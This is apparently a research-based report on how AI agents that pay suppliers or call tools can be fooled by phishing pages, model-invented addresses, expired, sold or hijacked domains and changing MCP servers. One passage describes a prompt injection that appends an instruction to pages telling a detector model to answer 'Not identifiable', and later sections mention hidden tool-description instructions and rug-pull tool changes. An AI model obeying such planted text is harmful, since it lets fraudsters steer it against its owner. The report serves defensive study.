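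| Detector | Test | Phishing pages caught | Honest pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishpedia, 277 brands | Li and colleagues | 40.2% | 0.3% |
| Phishpedia, about 20,000 brands | Li and colleagues | 72.8% | 1.3% |
| KnowPhish detector, about 20,000 brands | Li and colleagues | 86.9% | 1.9% |
| Phishpedia, original list | Ji and Kim | 35.2% | 2.5% |
| Phishpedia, 190 brands added | Ji and Kim | 43.2% | 1.2% |
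| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Ji and Kim | 90.5% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | Ji and Kim | 93.9% | 2.9% |

A longer brand list helped Phishpedia much more in the first test than in the second. Ji and Kim's additions covered nearly all the brands in their data, but on about 96% of the pages that Phishpedia still called harmless, no logo was similar enough to a stored one. Li and colleagues stored several logos for each brand, which probably explains much of the difference.

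The language models received each page's address, screenshot and code but no list. They caught the most phishing, but they also flagged or were unsure about some honest pages. GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged only seven of the 243 honest pages but was unsure about another 54. An agent that stopped whenever the model flagged a page or was unsure would have stopped at about one in four honest pages with GPT-4.1 and about one in nine with Gemini. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may be unsure less often. The honest pages in both tests came from well-known brands or popular sites, so the false-alarm rates may not hold for a small paper supplier.

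Li and colleagues also ran the detectors on 10,000 pages from web traffic in Singapore. The KnowPhish detector reported 699 pages, of which 681 were phishing. Phishpedia with its original list reported 54, of which 17 were phishing. Many of the imitated brands were local, such as the bank DBS and the postal service SingPost, and a short international list tends to omit them. Nobody labelled the pages that no detector reported, so the number of missed phishing pages is unknown.

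Attackers can now produce pages that evade logo matching without trying to. Phishpedia, a logo-matching detector, caught 15.5% of the usable imitation pages that language models wrote for *PhishGen* (2026). The brand's name or other text appeared on 84.4% of the pages, but its logo appeared on only 18.2%. Pages with a logo were much easier to catch. Detectors that also read the text should catch many of the others. When Li and colleagues removed the text-reading part of their detector in their own test, the share of pages it caught fell from 87% to 70%.

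An attacker can mislead software that reads a page's text. Li and colleagues tested their language model on 200 phishing pages, and it named the brand correctly on 81% of them. When they added an instruction at the end of each page telling the model to answer "Not identifiable", accuracy fell to 55.5%. When they instead replaced the text with a picture of the page, accuracy fell to 5%, and using a model that could read images raised it to only 60%. An attacker can also hide the fraudulent page from the detector by showing automated visitors a harmless one.

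### Small brands, extra domains and resellers

A supplier like Harwick probably wouldn't be on any public list, so a perfect copy of its payment page would pass every list-based detector in the table, because they treat an unrecognised brand as harmless. Even KnowPhish's list of 20,000 brands left out Bank Promerica and Minnesota's unemployment insurance service, which phishers imitated in the test. Missing brands caused about 16% of the detector's failures to catch phishing. In more than half of the failures, it could not identify any brand from the logo or the text.

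Lists also go out of date. Li and colleagues found that only 118 of the 391 brands imitated in a phishing sample from late 2022 also appeared in a sample from about three years earlier. New companies attract imitators quickly. *186 Fake AI Domains Tied to ClickFix, Search Hijacks* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the browser company Island counted 186 domains that imitate AI brands. Some of these domains lead to software that takes over the browser.

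The firm in the invoice example could solve much of this problem by building its own brand list from the contracts and invoices it already holds, since it pays a limited number of suppliers. If a page then used Harwick's name, the agent could compare the page's address with Harwick's real domain. The list wouldn't cover suppliers the firm has never paid, but it would cover the ones an invoice fraudster is most likely to impersonate.

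False alarms come mostly from two sources. In Li and colleagues' test, about 45% arose because the detector matched a page to the wrong brand, and 43% because its list lacked one of the brand's genuine domains. Large companies use many domains, and ownership is hard to look up. Li and colleagues could find the owner for at most 27% of the popular domains they checked. They filled some gaps in the list by counting a parent company's domains as genuine for its subsidiaries, and the reverse. Without that step, a detector could report facebook.com as an imitation of Meta, because Meta's logo appears on it. Ji and Kim found the same weakness. After they lengthened Phishpedia's list, all three of its remaining false alarms involved a parent brand and its subsidiary.

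A legitimate reseller can fail the test even when the list of domains is complete. A shop that sells Harwick's paper may, like a phishing page, display Harwick's logo and ask for a login and a card number on a domain that Harwick doesn't own. Li and colleagues' breakdown of false alarms has no category for resellers, so it doesn't show how many they cause. An agent should take a failed test to mean that the page is not on one of the brand's known domains, which doesn't prove fraud. A reseller may be what the agent's owner needs if the request was for Harwick's paper at the best price, but the mismatch is a good reason to stop if the invoice claims to come from Harwick itself.

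### Addresses that language models invent

An agent can also reach a lookalike domain without an attacker's link, by making up the address. A plausible address may belong to nobody until an attacker registers it. The security company Netcraft asked a model ordinary questions about where to log in to 50 brands. According to Apostol's *Vulnerable AI Delivers Phishing Links for Query Prompts*, 34% of the 131 hostnames the model suggested were wrong, and 29% were unregistered, parked or inactive. Models recall the domains of famous brands more accurately. Chiba and colleagues' five models recalled between 54 and 61 of the 64 genuine domains.

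For *Phantom Squatting* (2026), Unit 42 sent 685,339 prompts about 913 brands to two small models released in 2025 and collected 2.1 million different web addresses. About 37% did not lead to a site, and threat databases listed 13,229 (0.6%) as malicious. The rates are probably lower in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the prompts to make the models invent addresses.

Unit 42 also reports about 250,000 unregistered domains that attackers could buy, but its own breakdown doesn't support that number. Of the 809,455 addresses that led nowhere, 49.7% were missing pages on real domains and 39.5% were invented subdomains of real domains. Outsiders can't normally register either kind. The remaining 10.8%, about 87,000 addresses, had unregistered domains, so there can be at most about 87,000 such domains.

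Attackers later registered some of the invented names. On 8 March 2026, both models produced addresses on a domain resembling a postal service's online marketplace, and on 31 March somebody registered it and put up a phishing site. Another postal lookalike, which delivered a malicious Android app, appeared 51 days after its name was invented. Unit 42 concludes that attackers are exploiting models' inventions, but we can't tell from these cases where the attackers got the names or whether any victim arrived through a model. An attacker imitating a postal service may think of the same obvious name independently. In one case involving a bank in the United Arab Emirates, the attacker had registered the domain 11 months before the models produced it.

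Whatever the attackers' method, the agent should take addresses from its owner's records or a source it can check, and treat any address from a model's memory as a guess. The 30-day age rule works better here than against most phishing, because the two postal domains became dangerous as soon as somebody registered them. It would not have stopped the bank's imitator, whose domain was already nearly a year old.

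### New domain endings

The number of domain endings under which someone could register a brand's name is about to grow. In 2026, ICANN opened its first round of applications for generic top-level domains since 2012, and 1,610 applications are going forward, according to CircleID's *ICANN Confirms 1,610 New gTLD Applications as Contention Falls Ahead of Evaluation*. Google applied for endings including .api, .mcp and .agent, and Meta also applied for .agent, according to TechRadar's *Could .chatgpt and .claude be the next generation of web domains?* MCP is the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets agents use tools other people run. Companies also want 333 endings for their own brands, though few such endings from the 2012 round were widely used, according to Marks & Clerk's *Brand Popular For New GTLDs In More Ways Than One* (2026).

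Each domain ending open to the public gives an attacker another place to register "harwick". ICANN checks whether a proposed ending is too similar to others, but that check doesn't cover the names later registered under it. The 2012 round suggests that some new endings will attract abuse. Two endings from that round, .top and .xyz, accounted for 12% of the attacker-created domains in Mashood and Nabeel's data, compared with 31% for the far larger .com. Price and registration rules will probably matter more than the number of endings, given Nosyk and colleagues' findings on discounts and restrictions.

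The endings aimed at software, such as .mcp and .agent, could mislead agents. An agent might take harwick.mcp for the supplier's official tool server, but the address would be evidence of that only if the registry required registrants to prove who they were. The rules set by the organizations applying to run .mcp and .agent will determine whether either ending is evidence of a service's honesty. TechRadar expects no new ending to go live before the second half of 2027. Until then, an address ending in .mcp will not work in the ordinary domain name system, and an agent that produces one has probably made it up.

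## What happens when a trusted domain or service changes hands

A domain that an agent has reason to trust can pass to a new owner. Suppose a firm has paid its supplier Harwick through harwick.example for three years and keeps that domain on its supplier list. Harwick then closes and lets the domain expire, and a stranger registers it. A fraudulent payment page at harwick.example would still match the list. Researchers use the term residual trust for the trust that people and software still place in a domain after its owner has changed.

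### Four ways control can pass

Control of a domain can change hands in four main ways. The holder can stop paying for the name, after which the registry releases it and anyone can register it. The holder can sell the name, often together with a business or a piece of software. A thief can break into the holder's registrar account and change the domain's settings. A company can also leave a DNS entry pointing to a cloud service it no longer uses, and a stranger can claim the abandoned address at the cloud provider. The stranger then controls only that subdomain.

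| Route | Public records that change | Public records that stay the same | When an outsider could tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry and re-registration | Creation date, and often registrar and name servers | Old certificates in the logs | Weeks before the release, from the domain's status, and afterwards from the new creation date |
| Sale | Possibly registrar, name servers or registrant's details | Creation date | Possibly never, from the records alone |
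| Theft of the registrar account | Name servers or the addresses they return, and often a new certificate | Creation date, and the registrar unless the thief moves the domain | As soon as somebody compares the DNS answers with earlier ones |
| Abandoned subdomain | Sometimes a new certificate for the subdomain | The whole registration record, and usually the DNS entry | When the page changes or a certificate appears in the logs |

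Only expiry resets the creation date, so an agent that looks at nothing else will miss the other three routes.

### Expired names

A generic domain such as a .com name takes up to about 80 days to expire fully. PyPI, the public index of Python software packages, describes the usual stages in *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025). The holder first has up to 45 days to renew at the normal price. During the 30-day redemption period that follows, the holder can still recover the name for a fee of roughly $70 to $200 or more. The registry releases the name five days after that period ends. Country-code registries have their own timetables.

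An expired domain name stops working for at least 30 days before a stranger can register it, as So, Miramirkhani and colleagues point out in *Domains Do Change Their Spots*. An agent that contacts a supplier every day would notice the outage, but one that pays a single invoice a year could miss it and find a working site under a new holder. The encrypted connection would not reveal the change either, because the new holder can get a valid certificate by proving control of the domain, as easily as the old one could.

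So and colleagues tested how much residual trust an attacker could buy on a small budget. In August 2019 they looked for newly released domains that had received more than a million DNS lookups while active and that professional resellers had not taken. Including a pilot phase, they registered 201 domains for $1,464.64, or about $7 each. They set up servers that returned little more than an error page, and in four months these received 650.7 million requests from 5.5 million IP addresses. More than 2.6 million addresses remained after the researchers filtered out scanners and other bots. One domain had belonged to a service that many universities used to track their computer labs, and another to a component of Android apps. Some requests came from programs still trying to reach a service that no longer existed, as an agent with a saved tool address would.

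So and colleagues chose names that had been busy, which means these numbers don't describe an ordinary expired domain. In a preliminary trial, ten formerly quiet domains attracted no more requests than servers without a domain name, and only two of ten formerly busy ones clearly attracted more. Some of the 201 names had also belonged to malware operators. So and colleagues think most of the 201 posed no significant risk, but they found that somebody who picks carefully can get a few valuable names for very little money.

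An expired domain name can also let its new holder take over blocks of internet addresses. Schlamp, Gustafsson and colleagues (2014), in *The Abandoned Side of the Internet*, searched the public database of RIPE, the organisation that allocates internet addresses in Europe. Network operators often accept control of a contact email address in this database as proof that somebody holds the listed network. Of the 21,061 domain names in the contact addresses, 214 had expired. The researchers conclude that these 214 names control 773 blocks of 256 addresses each, but in their analysis they link the blocks to only 65 of the names. About 90% of the blocks were still in use, so a hijacker would have disrupted a working network and probably drawn attention. The other 73 blocks had shown no activity for more than six months, and an attacker could have used them unnoticed.

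An attacker registered the lapsed domain of a company called LinkTel, then wrote to an internet provider from the company's own email address and got LinkTel's networks connected. Anyone checking the records would have found LinkTel's name and email address. The attacker used the networks for several months to send spam, among other things. When LinkTel recovered and complained, the provider at first refused to act because it couldn't tell which party to believe.

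### Failed companies and package maintainers

Dylan Ayrey of Truffle Security bought the domain of a failed start-up, recreated its employees' email addresses and used "Sign in with Google" on the services the company had used. As he reports in *Millions of Accounts Vulnerable due to Google's OAuth Flaw*, he got into old accounts at Slack, Zoom, ChatGPT and others, including HR systems that held social security numbers. When a user signs in this way, Google sends the service the user's email address and the company's domain, and both look the same after a stranger has bought the domain.

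Google also sends an identifier for each user that is meant to be permanent and would reveal that a domain had a new owner. But Ayrey quotes an engineer at a large company who said the identifier changed in about 0.04% of logins, affecting hundreds of the company's legitimate users a week. Services therefore relied on the domain and email address instead.

Ayrey's estimate of how many accounts are at risk is much weaker than his demonstration. He found more than 100,000 domains of failed start-ups for sale and assumed each start-up had ten employees using ten services each, which gives ten million accounts. By his own figure, half of start-ups use Google for email, which would cut the total to five million. Google closed his report in October 2024 with no plan to fix the problem, but reopened it that December, paid him $1,337 and said it was working on a fix.

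An agent can make the same mistake about a supplier that the services in this case made about a user. If the agent emails accounts@harwick.example to confirm new bank details, the reply will come from whoever holds the domain now.

PyPI now acts on expired email domains before they change hands. An attacker who registers a maintainer's lapsed domain can receive the password-reset email for the maintainer's account and publish malicious versions of the package, as happened to at least one PyPI project in 2022. Accounts active since the start of 2024 also require a second login factor, but accounts last active before then may not have one. PyPI uses a commercial service to check the status of every domain in its users' email addresses each day. When a domain enters the redemption period that follows expiry, PyPI treats the address as unverified and sends no password resets to it. Between early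 June and mid-August 2025, it withdrew verification from more than 1,800 addresses.

The check works because it looks for a stage that comes before a domain is released. An agent's owner could run it on a list of approved suppliers at almost no cost. But it covers only expiry. PyPI says it will not detect transfers of domains that never expire, because it assumes both parties agreed to them.

By January 2026, attackers were registering the expired domains of developers who had published programs in the Snap Store, run by Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu. They then took over the developers' accounts and issued malicious updates to programs that people already trusted. Alan Pope, a former Canonical developer, described the attacks in *Malware Peddlers Are Now Hijacking Snap Publisher Domains* (2026). Risky Bulletin's *Domain resurrection attacks come to Canonical's Snap Store* reports at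 least two hijacked accounts, which used the domains storewise.tech and vagueentertainment.com. A user who checked the publisher of an update would have seen the same account as before.

### Sold services

The buyer of a domain or service legally acquires its reputation and can also receive its accounts, keys and update rights. In February 2024, a company called Funnull bought polyfill.io and its GitHub account. The domain served a small script that helps old browsers display modern pages, and well over 100,000 websites loaded the script directly from it. The FBI listed Funnull's scam infrastructure in 2025, but the company was little known at the time of the sale.

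The script's original author raised concerns after hearing about the sale. Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for millions of sites, also responded to the sale by offering a safe copy on 29 February, in *polyfill.io now available on cdnjs* (2024). Cloudflare (2024) later found that its monitoring system had first recorded malicious scripts linked to the domain on 8 June, 100 days after it published the copy. The public learned of them on 25 June, when the security company Sansec published *Polyfill supply chain attack hits 100K+ sites* (2024). The domain's registrar put it on hold two days later. About a week after the discovery, 384,773 sites still linked to it, according to a count by the research company Censys, reported in TechRadar's *Polyfill code breach much bigger than previously thought*.

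An agent that tested the script during those weeks would probably have found nothing wrong. The code that Sansec decoded sent visitors to a betting site, but it ran only on phones, so an agent running on a server would never have triggered it. The code also skipped visitors who appeared to be site administrators. On most sites it targeted every remaining visitor who arrived from another site, but only 10% to 20% of other page views, depending on the hour.

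A case that came to light in April 2026 left more traces. Austin Ginder, who maintains websites, reconstructed it in *Someone Bought 30 WordPress Plugins and Planted a Backdoor*. WordPress is software for running websites, and plugins are add-ons for it. The developers of more than 30 plugins had listed their business on Flippa, an online marketplace, and a buyer known only as "Kris" paid a six-figure sum for it in early 2025. Ginder gives these dates:

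| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May 2025 | A new publisher account appears on WordPress.org |
| July 2025 | Flippa publishes an article about the sale |
| 8 August 2025 | The new account's first update adds a backdoor, described as a compatibility check |
| 30 August 2025 | The registration record of the business's domain shows a new name, in Zurich |
| 5–6 April 2026 | The backdoor starts to deliver malicious code |
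| 7 April 2026 | WordPress.org closes all 31 plugins |

The new publisher account was visible almost three months before the backdoor, and the changed registration record seven months before the attack, so anyone watching could have asked questions in time. But WordPress.org does not tell users when a plugin changes owner, and it does not review the new owner's code more closely. The security company Wordfence (2026) also attributes the backdoor to the sale. The forced update that followed disabled the backdoor but left the injected code on sites the attacker had already reached.

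The registration record was unusually informative here because it showed a registrant's name, though the name may be false. Ginder also recalls a 2017 case in which a buyer paid $15,000 for a plugin with 200,000 installations, or 7.5 cents per installation, and used it to insert advertisements for loans.

### Stolen accounts and abandoned subdomains

Anyone who gets into a company's registrar account can redirect its website and email and obtain valid certificates in its name. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq from autumn 2026, companies often protect this account poorly, for example with a shared password, because it belongs to the marketing department rather than the security team. The best defence is a registry lock, which means the registry won't transfer the domain or change its name servers until it has confirmed the request with named people through a separate channel. A stolen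 password alone should therefore not be enough to make these changes.

An agent could compare a domain's name servers with those it recorded earlier, but a thief can redirect the site's payment page by editing the DNS records on the existing name servers. The agent would then have to notice a new IP address or certificate, which honest services also change for technical reasons, often without changing owners.

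An abandoned subdomain is harder still to detect, because the domain's registration doesn't change. Suppose Harwick once ran its shop on a rented cloud address, pointed shop.harwick.example to it, and later cancelled the rental without removing the DNS entry. Anyone who later rents that address controls what appears at shop.harwick.example. *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (2024) measured the time from the first malicious page on such subdomains until the owner corrected the DNS entry. Many owners corrected it within 15 days, but more than a third of the hijacks lasted longer than 65 days, and some lasted over a year. The number of subdomains under attack at the same time grew from late 2021 through 2023.

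The same thing can happen to an address on a hosting platform. The security company Koi reports that this happened to AgreeTo, an add-in for Microsoft's Outlook email whose developer had abandoned it. By July 2024, users were complaining that the product's own domain, agreeto.app, had expired. Google removed the matching browser extension in February 2025, but Microsoft's store kept the Outlook add-in, which loaded its content from outlook-one.vercel.app, a subdomain on the hosting platform Vercel. Somebody claimed the vacant subdomain, and the add-in was then used to steal about 4,000 login credentials. The store listing and the address it loaded were still the ones Microsoft had accepted. An agent could have found the expired product domain only by looking beyond the address it was about to use.

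### Approvals that nobody checks again

Some systems give people rights because they control a domain. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (Valapu, Jonker and colleagues, 2026), the newest study of this problem, measured how often those rights remained in three such systems after the domain's registration had ended.

Maven Central, a public store of Java software, lets a developer who proves control of example.com publish packages under the name com.example, and it does not check the domain again. By March 2026, the domain registrations behind 4,842 of 31,853 such names (15.2%) had ended since the check, typically 3.5 years earlier. The Ethereum Name Service, which links domains to cryptocurrency wallets, had the same problem with nearly a quarter of the links that it checks only once. It also offers a newer kind of link that it checks at every use, which cannot go stale in this way.

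For web certificates, which expire, the share was about 2.7%, measured among newly registered domains. Expiry limits the damage but does not remove it. In six months, Valapu and colleagues found 675,000 certificates that were still valid when their domain's registration ended. About 33,000 remained valid after somebody registered the domain again, and servers were still presenting 7,300 of these, for a median of 49 days. A domain's former holder can therefore have a valid certificate for it after somebody else has registered it. To exploit the certificate, they would have to divert the visitor's connection to their own server, which is much harder than buying a lapsed domain.

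An agent's saved approval of a supplier can also become outdated when the supplier's domain changes hands. If the agent's software checks the domain's records only when the agent's owner approves the supplier, its approved list will gradually fill with suppliers that no longer own their domains. Checking the records at each payment takes one lookup, and making approvals expire after a year would at least limit how long an outdated one lasts.

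### Detecting a transfer when names are hidden

Registrars now hide most registrants' names, so an agent usually can't detect a new domain owner by comparing the current name with the earlier one and has to rely on other signs. Valapu and colleagues call the comparison impractical for this reason, and So and colleagues note that hiding the data protected owners' privacy but removed a way to detect new owners.

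The creation date is the best of them, and it doesn't require a saved record. If the firm's oldest invoice from harwick.example dates from 2023 and the creation date is in 2026, the earlier registration must have ended in between. The agent should stop there, even if the domain is old enough to pass a 30-day rule. The owner may simply have forgotten to renew and then bought the name back. The security researcher Chaz Lever makes this point in Dark Reading's *Domain Abuse Sinks 'Anchors Of Trust'* and adds that watching only for expiry will miss other changes of owner. The test also fails where there is no creation date to compare. The .de registry leaves it out of its responses, and .ee has no RDAP server.

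A new registrar is much weaker evidence that a domain has changed hands. It may follow a sale or a theft, but the same owner may also have found a cheaper registrar. If the name servers change at the same time, that adds less evidence than it seems to. Registrars often host DNS as well, as Abley notes in *Trustworthy Transfers*, so an owner who changes registrar may get new name servers too. An agent that counted the two changes as independent warnings would overstate the evidence.

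A long gap in a domain's activity is another clue that its owner has changed. Valapu and colleagues assume that a registration has ended if the domain disappears from the registry's list of active names for 80 days or more, which matches the length of the expiry process. They chose a long gap to avoid mistaking a temporary fault for a change of owner, but this misses names that somebody registers on the day of release. An agent would need a supplier of historical DNS data to check for such gaps.

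A buyer who keeps the same registrar and name servers need not change any of these records. Pinning a cryptographic key is a stronger check, because someone who registers a lapsed name doesn't have the old holder's private key. Browsers once supported this for websites through HTTP Public Key Pinning, but dropped it because it was difficult to use and a mistake could make a site unreachable. According to So and colleagues, a browser also could not have told from a changed key whether the cause was an attack, a configuration error or an honest new owner. A seller can also give the buyer the key, so a matching key doesn't prove that the owner is the same.

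News of a sale has been a better warning than any technical record. The polyfill.io sale and the plugin sale were both public before the harm began. An agent that searches for a supplier's name with words such as "acquired" might find such news about a well-known service, but is unlikely to find any about a small paper merchant.

When one of these signs appears, the agent should ask its owner to confirm the change by telephone, using a number the firm already holds.

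### Innocent transfers and the missing rate

Most transfers are probably harmless. Companies merge, founders retire, and speculators buy lapsed names for the advertising income. By Infoblox's estimate, re-registration is so common that having had a previous owner is not by itself a reason to distrust a domain.

An honest developer on Maven Central can easily look suspicious. In 257 cases, somebody published new software after the domain had lapsed and before anyone else had registered it. These were most likely the original developers, who had stopped paying for the domain but kept working. In another 214 cases, new versions appeared after the domain had been registered again. Valapu and colleagues treat this group as the most dangerous. It may include takeovers, but also developers who never noticed that their old domain had a new holder. Telling them apart would require comparing the packages'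 signing keys and contents, which the researchers have not yet done.

This evidence doesn't show what share of transfers end in abuse. Case reports are written when something goes wrong, so they leave out buyers who kept a service running as before. The study by So and colleagues measured what an attacker could have collected, and only the researchers held the domains they studied. Schlamp and colleagues counted networks that an attacker could have hijacked. PyPI's 1,800 addresses belong to people whose domains were expiring, and PyPI does not say how many of those domains an attacker would have wanted.

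To find how often transferred domains are abused, researchers would have to sample domains at the moment of transfer and follow all of them, including those that are never abused. This is feasible for expired names, because the creation date shows when the new registration began. Studying sales would require data from registrars or marketplaces, because the public record may not change. Researchers would also have to be able to see the abuse, and in the plugin case the backdoor went unused for eight months.

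## How often services change under the same name

Honest owners move to cheaper hosting, renew certificates and release new versions of their software, which changes the same records that someone who bought or stole the service would change. Drift is any change in where a service runs or what it does while its name stays the same. An agent that compares a service with its earlier state needs to know how often honest services drift, because a difference is a useful warning only if it is rare among honest services.

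### Addresses, hosts and name servers

An agent that returns to harwick.example can check whether the IP address, the company whose network the address belongs to, the domain's name servers or the certificate has changed since its last visit.

IP addresses change most often at large sites, which run servers in many places and spread visitors among them. *From req/res to pub/sub* (2025) looked up the 10,000 most popular domains from one location in central Europe and found addresses for 8,435. How often the addresses changed depended on the time to live (TTL), which is how long a resolver may reuse an answer before asking again. Among domains with a TTL of 300 seconds or less, the tenth that changed address most often did so at least 71 times in 300 successive lookups. Among domains with a TTL of 600 seconds or more, at least nine in ten did not change once. The TTL comes with every answer,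 so an agent can ignore a new address on a domain with a short TTL and look more closely if the domain had a long TTL at the agent's last visit.

Services change hosting companies less often than IP addresses, because each company has many addresses. Even so, a change of hosting company is weak evidence of fraud. Lim and colleagues found that phishers strongly prefer Amazon's cloud, but many honest businesses use it too, so moving there doesn't make a supplier more suspicious.

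Changes to DNS records are no better at separating phishing sites from honest ones. In the same study, 21.4% of the maliciously registered phishing domains changed their records frequently. Some of these changes were switches between DNS providers, such as from Cloudflare to Google, to use a particular provider's services, and honest owners switch for the same reason. Most of the phishing domains did not change their records often, so steady records aren't a sign of honesty either. Lim and colleagues also found no evidence that the domains answered differently depending on where the query came from. That possibility had been one reason to doubt lookups an agent makes from a data centre.

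The kind of change can be more informative than the number of changes. Every domain has a start-of-authority (SOA) record, which lists its main name server, its administrator's mailbox, and a serial number that normally rises with each edit. *DomainDynamics* (2024), a system that estimates a domain's risk at each stage of its life, tracks how often this record changes and whether the server or mailbox has changed. A new serial number alone suggests a routine edit, but a new mailbox suggests that someone else now administers the domain. The mailbox may also change when an owner switches DNS provider.

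### A weekly test for trusted domains

Some systems treat changes like these as a reason to withdraw trust. *DomainHarvester* (Chiba, Nakano and Koide, 2025) was designed to list trustworthy domains that few people visit, such as the sites of small suppliers. It built two lists by following links, one from the websites of the world's 2,000 largest companies and the other from those of 3,735 companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. Each week it visited every linked domain, compared the results with the previous week's, and dropped any domain that failed one of five rules. The table gives the rules in the order the system applies them, with the number of domains dropped on 25 November 2022.

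| A domain fails if | Global list (103,255 domains) | Japanese list (98,108 domains) |
|---|---|---|
| its set of name servers changed, or the domain no longer exists | 519 | 339 |
| its site used an expired certificate at any point | 671 | 1,195 |
| its site could not be reached at any point | 141 | 179 |
| it lost more than half of its links from the starting websites | 41 | 11 |
| it started, stopped or continued to show a parking page | 126 | 201 |

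The system stops at the first rule a domain fails, so only the first row is a complete count. No rule checks IP addresses. A renewed certificate doesn't count against a domain either, because the certificate rule is meant to detect neglect.

The first row roughly measures how often ordinary domains change name servers. Over eight weekly comparisons for the Japanese list, an average of 0.37% of domains failed that rule each week. At that rate, a firm with 100 suppliers would see about 19 changes a year. Most of the changes were probably innocent, since listed companies had chosen to link to these sites, though some of the domains had ceased to exist and a few may have been taken over by malicious owners.

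Chiba and colleagues acknowledge that owners can have good reasons for such changes, but they drop the domains anyway. This suits their purpose, because security software uses the list only to avoid false alarms and runs its usual checks on any domain that isn't listed. A machine-learning model trained on the failures then removes most of the remaining domains, which left 13,640 on the global list that week. Five of these were flagged as malicious by five or more VirusTotal scanners, compared with 16 of the 10,000 most popular sites.

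An agent that paid only suppliers on such a list would turn away most honest ones, and the ones it turned away would change over time. The Japanese list, for example, shrank from 46,385 domains to 2,703 in one week in November 2022. The five rules are better suited to deciding when an agent should recheck a supplier.

### Certificates that change every few weeks

Certificate changes are becoming less useful as a warning because sites must replace their certificates more often. The CA/Browser Forum (2025) is cutting the maximum life of a web certificate from today's 200 days to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in 2029, according to the timetable in Helme's *shorter certificates are coming*.

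If a site uses each certificate for as long as the rules allow, the chance of finding a new one at the next visit is the time between visits divided by the certificate's life:

| Maximum life | Agent visits every 30 days | Agent visits every 91 days |
|---|---|---|
| 398 days (until March 2026) | 8% | 23% |
| 200 days (now) | 15% | 46% |
| 100 days (from March 2027) | 30% | 91% |
| 47 days (from March 2029) | 64% | 100% |

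Many sites renew early, so the real figures will be higher. By 2029, an agent that stopped whenever it saw a new certificate would interrupt most of its monthly payments. It would be better to compare details that usually stay the same after a renewal, such as the certificate authority and any organisation named. If a supplier's certificate named the company last year and now names only the domain, the agent has a reason to ask why. The public key is less reliable because some sites create a new one at each renewal.

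Expired certificates should reveal neglect sooner. After its owner stops maintaining it, a site can keep a valid certificate for more than a year under the old limit, but for at most 47 days under the new one. Small firms that renew by hand will also have more chances to forget.

### What tool servers change

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol. When an agent connects, the server sends each tool's name, description and input schema, which is a formal list of the fields a call may contain. A language model uses these definitions to choose a tool and fill in the fields. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) notes that the protocol requires neither cryptographic proof of a server's identity nor a check that its content is unchanged. An agent therefore trusts a server because of its web address or its location on the computer. The paper's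 catalogue of 38 threats includes the rug pull, in which a provider alters a tool after a user has approved it.

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, measured how much servers change, using all the servers in the public MCP registry, the official directory of MCP servers. In August 2026, the registry listed 21,643 servers, of which 8,900 had published more than one version. Kraishan compared each version with the one before it on the three things the registry tracks: the description, the software packages and the remote address.

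| What changed between versions | Share of the 8,900 servers |
|---|---|
| Any of the three | 51.1% |
| Something changed silently | 40.6% |
| Description | 36.4% |
| Package added | 11.1% |
| Remote address added | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 9.4% |
| Remote address removed | 6.6% |
| Remote address moved to a different host | 4.2% |

A silent change alters the meaning or destination but leaves every identifier the same. The 40.6% is less alarming than it sounds because every rewritten description counts as silent, and about nine in ten servers with a silent change had rewritten a description. The registry limits descriptions to 100 characters, so many of these changes may just be better wording. The percentages also exclude servers with a single version. Across the whole registry, 21% of servers had changed.

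When a server moves to a different host, as 370 did, requests to the same name go to another machine, along with any data or credentials they contain, and the protocol doesn't notify the agent. Kraishan does not call these moves malicious and thinks most are routine migrations, but neither the registry nor the agent can distinguish a migration from a takeover. Only about 36% of version records list a remote address, so the share that moved is probably above 4.2% among servers that have one.

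None of the registry's 72,606 version records includes tool definitions, so a provider could rewrite every tool on a server without changing anything in the registry. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents cope with changing servers, reports that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1% by the latest versions. The share of remote servers that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks, mainly because of failed deployments, which are at least easy for an agent to notice.

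### Silent change, popularity and weak servers

Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for security weaknesses. The scanner found at least one serious weakness in 11.1% of them, usually that anyone on the network could use the server without logging in. In a sample Kraishan checked by hand, 56% of the scanner's findings were real. Correcting for these errors lowers the share of servers with a serious weakness to about 7.6%.

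Servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a serious weakness. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't, so the weakness was less than 2.96 times as common. If 8% of the other servers had one, for example, about 20% of the silently changing ones would. Kraishan suggests that careless development causes both the changes and the weaknesses. The comparison doesn't adjust for code size, and a larger program gives a scanner more to find and a developer more to change. An agent could use a history of silent changes as a quick way to pick out servers for closer inspection, but it isn't evidence that anyone has tampered with them.

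The scanner found no server with hidden instructions in its tool descriptions, the attack that security researchers most often demonstrate. But it could extract tool definitions from only 4,238 of 13,051 code repositories, and it would have missed disguised instructions.

Popularity was a poor guide to safety. Users can give a project a star on GitHub, which hosts most of the code, and the number of stars had almost no correlation with the number of weaknesses (0.008, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The tenth of servers with the most stars was somewhat safer, with a serious weakness in 7.5% of them, but the rate followed no pattern across the other tenths. It was highest, at 18.6%, in the second-lowest tenth. Popularity can't explain the difference between that tenth and the lowest one, because more than 7,000 servers have no stars and both tenths consist of such servers. This rules out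 Kraishan's speculation that servers in the second-lowest tenth have enough visibility to attract users but not reviewers.

In a statistical model that controlled for code size and age, the odds of a serious weakness were about a fifth as high for a server with 1,000 stars as for one with none. But popular servers also tend to be larger, which raises the odds. Stars, size, age, recent maintenance and licence together explained only about 5% of the variation. An agent choosing between two unfamiliar servers shouldn't prefer one just because it has a few dozen more stars.

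### Most servers stay the same for months

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) found less change than the 51.1% figure suggests. It compared 120 copies of the registry saved between 30 April and 28 July 2026. Of the 18,748 servers with enough observations, 75.2% never changed their registry entry, and the most active 5% made 61% of all the changes. The two studies roughly agree on the share of all servers that changed, which was about a quarter in Bharti's data and about a fifth in Kraishan's.

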